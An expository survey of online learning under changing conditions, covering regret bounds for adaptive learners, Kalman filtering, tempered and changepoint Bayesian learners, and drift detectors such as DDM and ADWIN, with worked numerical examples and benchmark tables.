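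A learner with low regret on every interval also has low regret when recent losses count more than old ones. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, study regret in which the weight of a loss is multiplied by λ at each later step. They show that this discounted regret is a weighted average of the regrets on all intervals that end at the current step, and that the average length of these intervals is at most 1/(1−λ). With λ = 0.99, the discounted regret of a strongly adaptive learner thus has the same bound as its regret on an interval of 100 steps. One run of the learner gives the corresponding bound for every λ, so the user does not have to choose one.

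For curved losses, Yang and colleagues also compare running many copies with running few. With one parameter to learn, 2,000 steps and λ = 0.99, their bound, ignoring constants, is about 13 with a copy for every step and about 43 with a logarithmic number of copies.

### Segments of unequal length

Switching regret is the sum of a learner's regrets over consecutive segments that make up the stream. If the learner knew the segments in advance, it could restart at each boundary, and its regret would be on the order of the sum of the square roots of their lengths. Fixed share does not adapt to segments of very different lengths. Its switching regret is of order √(mT ln(T/m)) for a stream of length T with m segments and losses between 0 and 1.

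*Online Convex Optimisation* (Pasteris, Hicks and colleagues, 2024) presents RESET, an algorithm that achieves regret of the same order as a learner told the segments in advance, and removes the logarithm in earlier methods' bounds. RESET runs copies of a learner that restart every step, every 2 steps, every 4 steps and so on. It starts with the forecast of the shortest-lived copy and mixes in the forecasts of the others one at a time, from shorter-lived to longer-lived. Each copy's mixing weight returns to one half when that copy restarts, then shifts toward whichever of the two forecasts being mixed has the smaller loss.

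Suppose a stream of 1,000,000 steps has nine segments of 100 steps and one of 999,100. The square roots of the segment lengths add up to 1,090, whereas the expression for fixed share gives about 10,700. However, the proof multiplies the first figure by at least 13.7, which makes it larger than the second. RESET is therefore a theoretical advance that may matter in practice only for much longer streams. It also guarantees low regret only in total, not on each segment.

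### Following a target that keeps moving

For a comparator that moves in many small steps, counting switches is no help, because almost every step is a switch. The path length P is then the better measure, and the best possible order of dynamic regret for general convex losses is √(T(1+P)). Online gradient descent, which moves its choice against the slope of the latest loss by a step size η, attains this order if η fits the amount of movement. The standard bound, which *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) restates for use in running batteries, is

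$$\frac{5D^2P'}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\,T G^2}{2}$$

P' is the path length plus one, D is the largest distance between two choices, and G is the steepest slope of any loss. With D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, the best step size is 0.022 for a fixed target (P' = 1) and 0.22 for a target with P' = 100.

| Step size | Bound, target at rest | Bound, P' = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 224 | 11,300 |
| 0.22 | 1,130 | 2,240 |

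Since the regret here cannot exceed 10,000 anyway, the small step size gives no guarantee for the moving target. Ader, an algorithm by Zhang, Lu and Zhou, avoids having to choose one step size by running gradient descent with a range of them in parallel and weighting each by its results.

Ader's bound depends only on the total movement, even if all of it happens in a short period. RESET does better on such concentrated movement when its copies use gradient descent, because the bound √((1+P)T) then applies to each segment separately. If a target moves a total of 100 during the first 10,000 of 1,000,000 steps and then stops, Ader's bound is about 10,000 and RESET's is about 2,000, ignoring constants.

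### Faster rates for curved losses

Squared error and log loss are curved, so the loss rises faster and faster as the choice moves away from the best one. A small error then does much less harm, and the best order of dynamic regret improves to T^(1/3) P^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of parameters. Baby and Wang proved this in 2021 with a long argument. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that starts from switching regret.

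The analysis replaces the moving comparator with a stand-in that stays still until the comparator is more than a distance ε away, then jumps to it. If the comparator moves a total distance P, the stand-in makes at most P/ε jumps. For curved losses, a learner can follow each jump with added regret of order log² T, where T is the number of steps. The stand-in's loss exceeds the comparator's by an amount proportional to ε at each step, or Tε in total. Balancing P/ε against Tε gives a bound of order √(TP), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is no better than for losses without curvature.

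The improvement comes from a random stand-in whose average position at each step equals the comparator's. For a single number, rounding achieves this. With ε = 0.1, a comparator at 0.37 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3, and one random draw serves the whole sequence so that the rounded value rarely jumps. Squared error at a point v, compared with the comparator u and an observation y, differs by

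$$(v-y)^2 - (u-y)^2 = (v-u)^2 + 2(v-u)(u-y)$$

The last term averages to zero because v equals u on average, so the extra loss is only of order ε² per step. Balancing P/ε against Tε² gives ε = (P/T)^(1/3) and a regret of order T^(1/3) P^(2/3). For T = 10,000 and P = 10, T^(1/3) P^(2/3) is 100, while √(TP) is about 316. The random sequence is used only in the proof, not by the learner.

This agrees with the result for a drifting average. If the target moves by d at every step, P is dT, and the regret per step is of order d^(2/3). For d = 0.01 this is 0.046, and the best moving average had a squared error of 0.057. For rare jumps the rate is too high. A single jump of size 1 in 1,000,000 steps gives 100, while one restart adds only a logarithmic regret of about 14.

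### The cost of many parameters

For some curved losses, the number of parameters d also matters. It matters for squared prediction error, for example, because each observation provides information about only one combination of the parameters. The bound of Wang, Yang and colleagues has a factor of d^(2/3) in this case. In October 2026, Li and colleagues lowered the factor to d^(1/3) and proved that no learner can do better when T is at least of order d². An AI research system, Colombo, did nearly all of the work.

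A rough calculation explains the factor. Suppose each observation concerns only one of d coordinates, as when a shop learns a customer's opinion of one type of product at a time. Each coordinate then has T/d observations. If all coordinates move equally, each moves a total of P/√d. Adding up d separate regrets gives

$$d\left(\frac{T}{d}\right)^{1/3}\left(\frac{P}{\sqrt d}\right)^{2/3} = d^{1/3}\,T^{1/3}P^{2/3}$$

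With 100 parameters, 1,000,000 steps and P = 10, this is about 2,150. The earlier factor gives 10,000, which is higher than the 3,160 that √(TP) guarantees without using curvature. Li and colleagues' method combines copies that differ in starting time and in how much movement they allow for. A further step combines it with gradient descent, so the result matches whichever bound is lower.

The table lists what each method needs to know in advance and its regret if the best choice never changes, leaving out constants. All of the methods also need a limit on the size or slope of the losses. "Interval" means any interval of length τ.

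| Method | Regret | Needs to know | If nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, log loss | ln N + k ln(N−1) + (T−1)H | Switching rate α | ln N + αT |
| A copy for every step, curved losses | d log τ + log T per interval | Curvature | d log T |
| Copies on blocks, convex losses | √τ log T per interval | Nothing further | √T log T |
| Gradient descent, convex losses | √(T(1+P)) | T and P | √(T(1+P)) |
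| Ader, convex losses | √(T(1+P)) | T | √T |
| RESET, convex losses | Sum of √(segment length) | T | √T |
| Li and colleagues, curved losses | d + d^(1/3) T^(1/3) P^(2/3), or √(T(1+P)) if lower | T and curvature | d, times logarithms |

Gradient descent with a step size chosen for a moving target keeps making updates that are too large after the target stops, so it is the only method in the table that incurs the extra loss for the full expected movement even when the target doesn't move.

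### From intervals to moving targets

Low regret on every interval does not guarantee that a learner follows a moving target well, although textbooks have suggested that it does. In *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, Wang and colleagues constructed counterexamples. In one, the losses are linear, the choices lie in a ball, and a sequence of choices has regret of at most √τ on every interval of length τ. Its dynamic regret is of order P^(2/5) T^(3/5), which is higher than √(TP) by a factor of (T/P)^(1/10). That factor is modest, about 3 for T = 1,000,000 steps and P = 10.

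Whether low interval regret is enough by itself for the best order of dynamic regret depends on the shape of the set of choices. Suppose the comparator moves along the rim of a disc, and at each step its current point has the lowest loss in the disc. Any fixed point in the disc is then noticeably worse than the comparator at some of these steps. A point just outside the rim, where two tangents meet, would do as well as the comparator at both of the corresponding rim points. Wang and colleagues use this extra room by running the interval learner on a ball of twice the radius with adjusted losses, then moving each choice back into the permitted set. This gives the best order of dynamic regret for both convex and curved losses. When a learner only divides its weight among N experts, the set has flat sides, and low interval regret is enough by itself.

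*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner with both properties. On every interval, its regret against a comparator that moves within the interval is of order √(τ(1+P)), where P is now the comparator's movement inside that interval. The guarantee also holds when changing the choice has a cost, as it does for an investor with transaction costs. If the cost per unit of movement equals the steepest slope of the losses, the bound rises only by a factor of about √2.

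The same method handles late feedback, such as credit outcomes that arrive a year after the loan decision. Jacobsen and colleagues treat each missing answer as a movement cost, and replace the interval's length in the regret bound with that length plus the sum of the delays. If every answer arrives 99 steps late, the bound is about ten times as large as with immediate answers.

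## Bayesian learners that expect change

The learner that needed 1,000 tosses to adapt after its coin changed applied Bayes' rule correctly, but it wrongly assumed that the coin's bias was fixed. A Bayesian learner can instead use a model of how the target changes, and Bayes' rule will then discount old data by the amount the model implies. Fixed share does this, since its switching rate acts as a prior on how often the best expert changes.

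A Bayesian learner's predictions are only as good as its model of change. Its designer has to decide whether the target moves slightly at every step or occasionally by a large amount, and how fast it changes.

### A target that takes a random walk

The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, tracks a hidden quantity that moves at random between noisy measurements. Engineers extended it for the Apollo spacecraft's navigation computer. In its simplest form, the mean of a stream takes a random step with variance q before each observation, and the observation adds noise with variance r. The learner's posterior is a bell curve with mean m and variance P, and each new observation leads to three operations:

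1. Add q to P, because the mean may have moved since the last observation.
2. Compute the gain K = (P + q)/(P + q + r), which is the share of the forecast's variance that comes from not knowing the mean.
3. Move m a fraction K of the way toward the observation, and multiply the variance P + q by 1 − K.

The variance after the third operation equals Kr. Once the gain has settled, the variance before the first operation is also Kr, so Kr = (1 − K)(Kr + q). This simplifies to

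$$K^2 = \frac{q}{r}\,(1-K)$$

For q/r = 0.01, K settles at about 0.095. The filter is then equivalent to exponential forgetting with a rate of 0.095, which matches a moving average over 20 observations. Exponential forgetting is therefore the Bayesian method for this kind of drift, and the formula gives the forgetting rate for a given amount of movement and noise.

The filter starts out much like a full-memory learner. With no prior knowledge, its first four gains are 1, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, compared with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for a full-memory learner. After 20 observations the filter's gain is 0.099 and has almost stopped falling, while the full-memory learner's is 0.05 and still falling toward zero.

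With several inputs, the filter keeps a variance for each weight and a covariance for each pair of weights. If a spam classifier has not seen a word for 100 messages, the variance of that word's weight has grown by 100q, so the next message with the word changes the weight by more than usual, an adjustment that a single forgetting rate for all weights can't make.

The gain depends on q, r and the inputs, but not on the answers, so a surprising observation doesn't make the filter learn faster. If the mean suddenly jumps, the filter corrects its estimate at the same rate as before.

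The table shows how much a wrong value of q affects the error in forecasting the next mean when the true q/r is 0.01. Errors are in multiples of r.

| Assumed q/r | Gain | Actual squared error | Squared error by the filter's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| 0.0025 | 0.049 | 0.13 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 1.6 |

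If the assumed q is wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the error rises by only about a quarter. If it is a hundred times too low, the error is five times what the correct q would give, and the filter's estimate of its own error is about fifty times too small. If the mean never moves, the error of a filter that assumes 0.01 stays at 0.05, while a full-memory learner's error falls to 0.001 after 1,000 observations.

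A filter can also adapt to change when its model of the drift is wrong. Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, fitted a curve to 300 observations from a process whose coefficients stay constant except for occasional jumps to new random values. The coefficients do not follow a random walk, but adding some variance q at every step still let the filter recover from jumps. With q near zero, it kept old estimates for too long, and with a very large q, it followed the noise. Duran-Martin concludes that an ideal method would adjust q as the data come in.

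However, when jumps are rare, a learner that assumes the wrong form of change can have much higher error. In the earlier example of one jump in 10,000 steps, a Kalman filter with q set to the average squared movement per step settles at the best fixed rate, but its total error is still 16 times that of a learner that restarts at the jump.

### Weakening the old posterior

Tempering makes a Bayesian learner gradually forget old data without needing a model of how the target moves. Before each update, the learner raises its old posterior to a power b slightly below 1 and rescales it to sum to one. With b as low as 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33. The hypotheses keep their ranking, but the learner is less sure of it.

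Tempering multiplies the log odds by b, so the evidence from each observation shrinks by a factor of b at every later step. The total weight of all past observations is therefore at most 1 + b + b² + …, or 1/(1−b). With b = 0.99, the learner's memory never exceeds about 100 observations, however many it has seen.

When the coin in the earlier example changes after 1,000 tosses, the tempered two-hypothesis learner has log odds of about 34, compared with 339 without tempering. Its log odds return to zero after an average of 69 tosses, and would take just as long after a million tosses at 0.7. Tempering helps a learner that starts from a uniform prior over all biases even more. That learner's forecast comes within 0.05 of the new bias after about 210 tosses with tempering, compared with 7,000 with full memory.

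If the coin never changes, tempering makes the uniform-prior learner's forecast about as noisy as an average over its limited memory. The noise adds about 0.0025 nats of loss per toss, or 25 nats over 10,000 tosses, whereas the full-memory learner loses about 4 nats in total. Tempering also doesn't let the learner adapt faster when the evidence is stronger. If the bias changes from 0.9 to 0.1, each toss gives much more evidence about which hypothesis is right, but the tempered learner still needs 69 tosses to switch because it held proportionally more evidence for the old hypothesis. The learner with a floor of 1/t² under its weights would need about 8.

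For the mean of normally distributed data, tempering divides the posterior variance by b, and the gain settles at 1 − b. With b = 0.99, this is again exponential forgetting at a rate of 0.01. Tempering and the Kalman filter behave differently when there are many parameters. Suppose the estimate of one weight has a variance of 0.01 and the estimate of another has a variance of 1. A Kalman filter that adds 0.01 to both variances doubles the first and hardly changes the second, while tempering with b = 0.5 doubles both. Li, Boyd and colleagues (2020) found in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning* that multiplying the variances worked much better and more reliably than adding to them.

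Under constant tempering, a weight's variance keeps growing while its input is absent. With a power of 0.99, the variance grows by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 steps, and the next observation can then move the weight far from its correct value. A variant called Bayesian forgetting mixes in a little of the original prior at each step, so the learner never becomes less certain than it was at the start.

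### Inferring the time since the last change

Changepoint methods assume that the target stays constant for a while and then jumps. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track one unknown, the run length, or time since the last change. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The learner can't observe which happened, so it keeps a probability for every possible run length. It also assumes a probability of change at each step, the hazard rate h.

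Each run length comes with its own forecast, based only on the data since that run began. After a new observation, the learner does the following:

1. Multiply the weight of each run length by the probability that its forecast gave to the observation.
2. Move a fraction h of every product to run length zero.
3. Leave the remaining fraction 1 − h with the old run, whose length is now greater by one.
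4. Rescale the weights to sum to one.

Suppose a coin has shown 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the last four were tails. For simplicity, the learner considers only two possibilities, that the current run includes all 100 tosses or only the last four. It starts from a uniform prior over biases, so the probability that the next toss is tails is 31/102 under the longer run and 5/6 under the shorter one. The hazard rate is 0.01, and the next toss is tails.

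| Run length before | Weight | Probability of tails | Product | Run length after | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.304 | 0.274 | 101 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.833 | 0.083 | 5 | 0.23 |
| (new run) | | | | 0 | 0.01 |

After two more tails, the longer run has a weight of 0.29 and the shorter one 0.68. In the last step, described in *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021), the learner predicts by averaging the forecasts of all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so it never has to declare that a change has happened.

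Under log loss, this is the same computation as Hazan and Seshadhri's method, which starts a new copy of a learner at every step, except that the new copy gets weight h instead of 1/t. Their method is therefore equivalent to a Bayesian learner that assumes changes become rarer over time.

The number of possible run lengths grows by one at each step, and the memory required grows with it. In *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, Mellor and Shapiro (2013) use the method to choose among options with changing rewards. To limit memory, they cite Adams and MacKay's remedy of dropping run lengths with very small probabilities.

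Choosing h too low adds little loss, as with the switching rate of fixed share. Over 2,000 tosses with one change from 0.7 to 0.3, the run-length learner with h = 0.001 loses on average at most about 15 nats more than someone who always knows the bias. With h a thousand times lower, the bound is only about 19 nats. By a rough calculation, the learner detects the change after about 20 tosses with h = 0.001 and about 40 with the lower value. With h = 0.1, the bound exceeds 200 nats. The actual loss would be smaller, but a learner that expects a new coin every ten tosses never gives long runs enough weight to make full use of them.

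### Catastrophic remembering

Li and colleagues used the name catastrophic remembering for a learner's failure to adapt to new data because it retains too much of the old. It is the opposite of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on a new task wipes out an old one. In their demonstration, a learner estimated the slope and intercept of a line from 40 noisy points that arrived one at a time. The first 20 came from the line 0.7x − 0.5 and the other 20 from its mirror image, −0.7x + 0.5. Ordinary Bayesian regression fitted the first line well and then failed to adapt to the second. Since it gives all points equal weight, its estimate after 40 points would be close to the flat line halfway between the two, which fits neither half of the data.

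Their own method tempers the posterior only when the data call for it. At each step, a binary change variable has the value 0 if the old posterior still applies and 1 if the learner should temper it first. The learner compares how well the two versions predicted the new data:

$$\text{log odds of a change} = \ln\frac{p(\text{data}\mid\text{tempered posterior})}{p(\text{data}\mid\text{old posterior})} + \text{prior log odds of a change}$$

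In the demonstration, this learner adapted to the second line. Its tempered posterior keeps the old estimate as a starting point, only with greater uncertainty, whereas a run-length learner starts again from nothing after a change.

A learner that decides after each observation whether a change has occurred can miss a change that takes several observations to show. Suppose the learner believes that a mean is 0, with a variance of 0.1, and the noise has a variance of 1. Tempering would raise the variance of the mean to 1, and the prior probability of a change is 0.1. Two observations arrive, both equal to 3. After the first, the probability of a change is 0.34, so the learner decides there was none and moves its estimate slightly. After the second, the probability is 0.27, and it again decides there was no change. A learner that kept both possibilities open would now give a probability of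 0.76 to the history in which the mean changed before the first observation and did not change again.

Li and colleagues use beam search to track several possible histories at once. Each history is a list of past yes-or-no decisions about whether a change occurred, with its own posterior. At each step, every history splits in two, and the learner keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones, with a rule to prevent them from being near copies of one another. In a test with a mean that jumped twice in 30 steps, the history with one jump was more probable until step 23, when the correct history with two jumps overtook it.

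They then tested linear regression, one example at a time, on three real streams. The malware data cover about 108,000 programs collected over 44 months, and the target is the share of 52 antivirus products that flagged each program. The gas data contain 2,926 readings from chemical sensors over three years. The electricity data contain about 45,000 records from two Australian states, and the target is the probability that the price has risen relative to the previous 24 hours. The table gives the mean absolute error, multiplied by 100.

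| Learner | Malware | Gas sensors | Electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change variable, six histories | 11.61 | 10.53 | 7.28 |
| Change variable, one history | 11.65 | 10.86 | 7.27 |
| Bayesian forgetting at a constant rate | 11.71 | 11.40 | 13.37 |
| Run length, six most probable | 12.93 | 24.34 | 12.49 |
| Ordinary Bayesian learner | 13.27 | 24.90 | 16.59 |
| New fit at every step | 16.6 | 27.71 | 12.48 |

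The ordinary Bayesian learner did far worse than the best method on every stream. Detecting changes with the change variable worked clearly better than forgetting at a constant rate only on electricity prices. The gap was modest on the gas sensors, and constant forgetting did nearly as well on malware. Beam search made little difference to the results, although it raised the running time on the malware data from two and a half hours to twelve.

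Restarting a linear model after each change was evidently the wrong way to adapt to these data, but the run-length learner's poor results are weak evidence against run-length inference in general. The learner had to relearn all its weights after each change, 482 of them for malware, and it predicted from the single most probable run length instead of averaging over run lengths. Li and colleagues tuned its hazard rate on early data from each stream, choosing 0.3 for malware, 0.6 for the sensors and 0.9 for electricity. At 0.9 the learner expects the relation to change at nearly every step, so it has almost no memory, and its error on electricity prices is nearly the same as that of a new fit at every step.

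The change variable also relies on assumptions, because the user has to choose the prior probability of a change and the strength of tempering. Li and colleagues acknowledge that searching for good values can be slow. For the sensors, they replaced tempering with Bayesian forgetting because it worked better. In image classification, where they rotated, shifted and rescaled all the images every three batches, constant forgetting scored 69.8% and the change variable 69.2%. They suggest that constant forgetting did well because these changes came at regular intervals.

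The same method can also date changes. Applied to books from 1900 to 2000, it showed that the words used most like "simulation" changed in the 1950s from words about deception to words about programming. In US congressional records, "atom" shifted in 1945 from being used like "element" to being used like "nuclear".

### Learning how much to forget

A learner can also use its own forecasts to estimate how much to forget. *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data* (Titsias, Galashov and colleagues, 2024) does this for the last layer of a neural network, which turns the features computed by the rest of the network into a prediction. Before each update, the filter multiplies the weights by a coefficient γ between 0 and 1 and adds enough noise to keep the overall spread of the prior unchanged. The learner forgets nothing when γ = 1 and returns to its original prior when γ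 = 0. After each label, a small gradient step moves γ toward values that would have made the label more probable.

One experiment tested how right and wrong assumptions about drift affect accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. In one version, the images came in random order, so there was no drift. In the other, the stream had ten stretches with ten kinds of object each, and the learner was not told when a new stretch began. The table gives the percentage of images each learner classified correctly before training on them. The scores are low because the learners trained only the last layer, on top of a network with random weights.

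| Forgetting | Random order | Ten kinds at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 1) | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Fixed (γ = 0.999) | 9.1 | 31.9 |
| Learned | 11.2 | 33.3 |

Each fixed assumption does well in the setting it fits and badly in the other. The learned coefficient comes close to the better of the two when the stream doesn't change and beats both when it does. The differences shrank when Titsias and colleagues also trained the rest of the network. The scores on the changing stream were then 47.4% without forgetting, 53.0% with a fixed γ, 53.5% with a learned γ and 49.5% with ordinary gradient descent.

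The task was to guess the locations of 37 million photographs, presented in the order people took them. A learned γ always did better than any fixed one. When the filter started from a network already trained on other images, it also learned faster than all the comparison methods.

Estimating γ still requires choosing the size of the gradient steps, though the results suggest that this choice matters less than choosing γ itself. On an artificial series with seven changes, the estimated γ fell sharply after each change but occasionally fell at other times too, which Titsias and colleagues attribute to outliers.

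### One framework for all of them

*A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) describes Bayesian learners that expect change as versions of one design, called BONE. Its three modeling choices are the predictor (such as a linear rule or a neural network), a variable that describes the change, and a rule for turning the old posterior into the next prior given that variable. Its two computational choices are how to update the posterior over the predictor's parameters and how to weight the possible values of the change variable.

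| Learner | What describes the change | What happens to the old posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | Nothing | It becomes the next prior |
| Kalman filter for a random walk | Nothing | Its variance grows by a fixed amount |
| Titsias and colleagues | A coefficient between 0 and 1 | It moves toward the original prior |
| Li and colleagues | A yes or no for every step so far | Its variance is multiplied after each yes |
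| Adams and MacKay | The run length | The original prior replaces it after a change |

The amount of computation depends on whether the learner tracks the run length (the time since the last change) or the full history of whether a change occurred at each step. After 20 steps there are 21 possible run lengths but more than a million possible histories, so a learner that tracks histories has to discard nearly all of them.

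Duran-Martin and colleagues used the framework to design a hybrid for streams with both slow drift and jumps. It keeps a single run length and computes the probability ν that the run continues. If ν is below a threshold, the learner resets to its original prior, which has mean m₀ and variance P₀. Otherwise it moves part of the way there, changing its mean from m to νm + (1−ν)m₀ and its variance from P to ν²P + (1−ν²)P₀. Even a small probability of change can have a large effect. If P = 0.01, P₀ = 1 and ν = 0.95, the variance rises to 0.107. With a noise variance of 1, the next observation then has about ten times as much influence as it would without the adjustment.

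The hybrid was compared with three other learners: a Kalman filter that adds a fixed variance, a learner with a Titsias-style coefficient, and a run-length learner that keeps only the most probable run length and resets completely.

- **Electricity demand.** A small neural network forecast demand an hour ahead from weather data between 2017 and 2020. The pattern of demand changed around March 7, 2020, probably because of Covid restrictions. The hybrid and the fixed-variance filter adapted fastest. The run-length learner had been resetting about twice a day until then, but afterward it found no further changes and adapted less. The hybrid also had the lowest error over the whole period.
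- **Steady rotation.** The correct weights of a two-input classifier turned by 5 degrees at every step, with no jumps. The hybrid was best. The run-length learner was much worse, and tracking more run lengths helped it but did not close the gap.
- **Slow drift with jumps.** The weights drifted slightly at each step and jumped to random values with a probability of 1%. The hybrid, the filter and the learned coefficient did about equally well, and the run-length learner with one run length was worst. With more than three run lengths and a well-chosen hazard rate, it overtook the hybrid.

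A run-length learner can thus be the best choice when the data contain jumps, provided that it keeps enough possible run lengths under consideration. When the drift is continuous, its model has the wrong form, so it either treats an outdated average as current or discards all its data, and no hazard rate avoids both. The filter with a fixed variance was the simplest method and did well in several of these tests, although, like the others, it benefited from tuning on early data from the same stream.

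Detecting changes more accurately also does not guarantee better forecasts. On curves made of joined polynomial pieces, the hybrid had the lowest forecast error even though it detected far fewer changes than occurred. Another method detected about the right number but predicted less well because it was slow to adjust its estimates.

### Outliers that look like changes

Surprising data may come from a new relation or from a single bad reading, and a learner that models change but not outliers treats both as change. Suppose a run-length learner has a good estimate of a mean, assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and sees a value six standard deviations away. Under the current run, the density of this value is about e<sup>−18</sup> times the density at the mean. Under a new run, whose mean has a prior centred on the old mean with a variance of 9, it is about e<sup>−3</sup> times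 that same density at the mean. Even with a hazard rate of 0.01, the odds are more than 30,000 to 1 that a change has happened, so the learner discards what it has learned because of one reading.

Duran-Martin and colleagues tested this with a curve whose coefficients jumped about once every 100 steps and whose noise often produced extreme values. The run-length learner, which kept all possible run lengths in this test, reset repeatedly. An ordinary Bayesian learner that never resets had a lower error until the first real change, after which its error rose sharply.

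To fix this, they gave an observation less weight the further it fell from the forecast. At a distance of 4 it counted half as much as one that matched the forecast, and at a distance of 12 a tenth as much. With this weighting, the run-length learner reset less often, still recovered from the real changes and had the lowest error of the three. But the weighting adds an assumption about the distance at which an observation starts to look like an outlier, which depends on how noisy the stream is and how large its real changes are.

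## The electricity price benchmark and the predictor that remembers one label

Most software for drifting streams pairs an ordinary classifier with a change detector and retrains the classifier when the detector signals a change. A Bayesian changepoint learner assigns a probability to each possible time of the last change, whereas these detectors only report whether a change has occurred. Researchers have often compared detectors by the classifier's accuracy on real streams, especially a set of Australian electricity prices. On that dataset, predicting that each label will match the previous one is more accurate than most of the detector-classifier pairs.

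### Three ways to decide when to forget

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced, monitors a classifier's mistakes. After i items with a running error rate of p, chance variation in that rate has a standard deviation of s = √(p(1−p)/i). If nothing changes, the error rate should fall or level off, so DDM records p and s at the point where p + s was lowest. It then acts on two thresholds:

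1. If p + s rises to p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub>, DDM issues a warning and starts to store new examples.
2. If p + s rises to p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>, it declares drift, discards the classifier and trains a new one on the examples stored since the warning.

If the error rate falls again after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose DDM monitors a spam filter that misclassifies 20% of its first 1,000 messages, and the error rate then jumps to 40%. If errors arrive at exactly these rates, the warning comes about 70 messages after the change and the alarm about 150 messages after it, so the new filter starts with the roughly 80 examples in between. If the change comes after 10,000 messages instead, the alarm takes about 420 messages, and after 100,000 it takes about 1,300. DDM averages errors over all messages since its last restart, so each new mistake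 changes the average less as messages accumulate, and the delay grows with the square root of the time since that restart.

In the original tests, the correct rule changed after every 1,000 examples. On the STAGGER rules, DDM reduced the final error rate of a decision tree from 26.5% to 1.6%, and of a neural network from 35.1% to 0.2%. It lowered the error rate of a perceptron, which can only learn a linear rule, by at most two percentage points on any of the eight artificial streams, and raised it slightly on three of them.

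ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the growing delay by directly comparing recent data with older data. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents a design that doesn't require users to guess how fast the data will change, and proves limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, such as a classifier's mistakes, and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part.

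Suppose the window covers 200 messages, with 30 mistakes in the first 150 and 25 in the last 50. The error rates are 20% and 50%, and the difference is about four times its standard deviation, so ADWIN drops the first 150 messages. A test that compared only the two halves of the window would be comparing 20% with 35%, a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, and might not raise an alarm.

Paired learners need no model of the normal error rate. Bach and Maloof (2008), in *Paired learners for concept drift*, run a stable learner, which uses all its experience, next to a reactive learner, which uses only a short recent window. The stable learner makes the predictions because it is more accurate while the concept stays the same. The method replaces it when the reactive learner has been sufficiently more accurate over the recent window. If the stream merely becomes harder to predict, both learners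 get worse and there is little reason to replace the stable one, whereas DDM would raise an alarm. Bach and Maloof tested the pair on two artificial and three real problems, including the electricity data, and it performed as well as or better than larger combinations of learners that need more computation.

### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose the average of a stream rises by g, and a single observation has a standard deviation of s. As with the coin that changed its bias, each observation after the change adds evidence that something has changed. On average, it adds about g²/(2s²) to the log odds. To keep the chance of failure down to p, the detector has to wait until the evidence reaches about ln(1/p). The delay is therefore about

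$$n \approx \frac{2s^2}{g^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

The factor s²/g² also follows from averaging, because the average of n observations has a chance error of s/√n, which is smaller than g only if n exceeds s²/g². The logarithm appears because the probability of a large chance error shrinks exponentially as n grows. In practice, the size of the shift and the exact earlier average are unknown, so detection takes a few times longer, but the delay is of the same order.

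The table applies the formula to a classifier with a 20% error rate, for which s is 0.4. With p = 0.01%, a well-designed detector raises at most about one false alarm per 10,000 items.

| Rise in error rate | Delay, p = 1% | Delay, p = 0.01% | Extra mistakes before the alarm, p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 37 | 74 | 15 |
| 10 points | 147 | 295 | 29 |
| 5 points | 590 | 1,180 | 59 |
| 2 points | 3,700 | 7,400 | 147 |

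Making false alarms a hundred times rarer only doubles the detection delay, but a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. A small shift that lasts long enough can therefore cause a classifier to make more extra mistakes than a large one.

A false alarm also causes mistakes, because it replaces a well-trained classifier with a new one. *DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues, 2020) reduces this harm by testing the new classifier for a trial period before adopting it. When the loss on the latest batch exceeds the best earlier loss by a set margin, DriftSurf starts a second model but keeps the first. During the trial, it predicts with whichever model did better on the previous batch, and at the end it keeps the one that did better over the whole trial. The detector can then be very sensitive, because most false alarms end with the old model still in place. Tahmasbi and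 colleagues point out that paired learners have no such trial period and can switch by mistake when nothing has changed. In their tests on eight data sets, DriftSurf generally did better than a leading detector and a leading combination of models.

### Prices that stay up or down for hours

The electricity data come from the New South Wales market and contain 45,312 half-hourly records from May 1996 to December 1998. The inputs include the time, the demand in New South Wales and Victoria, and the planned transfer of power between the states. The label is "up" if the price is above its average over the last 24 hours and "down" if it is below. During this period the market expanded to neighboring areas, which dampened extreme prices, so there is reason to expect drift, but nobody knows whether or when it happened.

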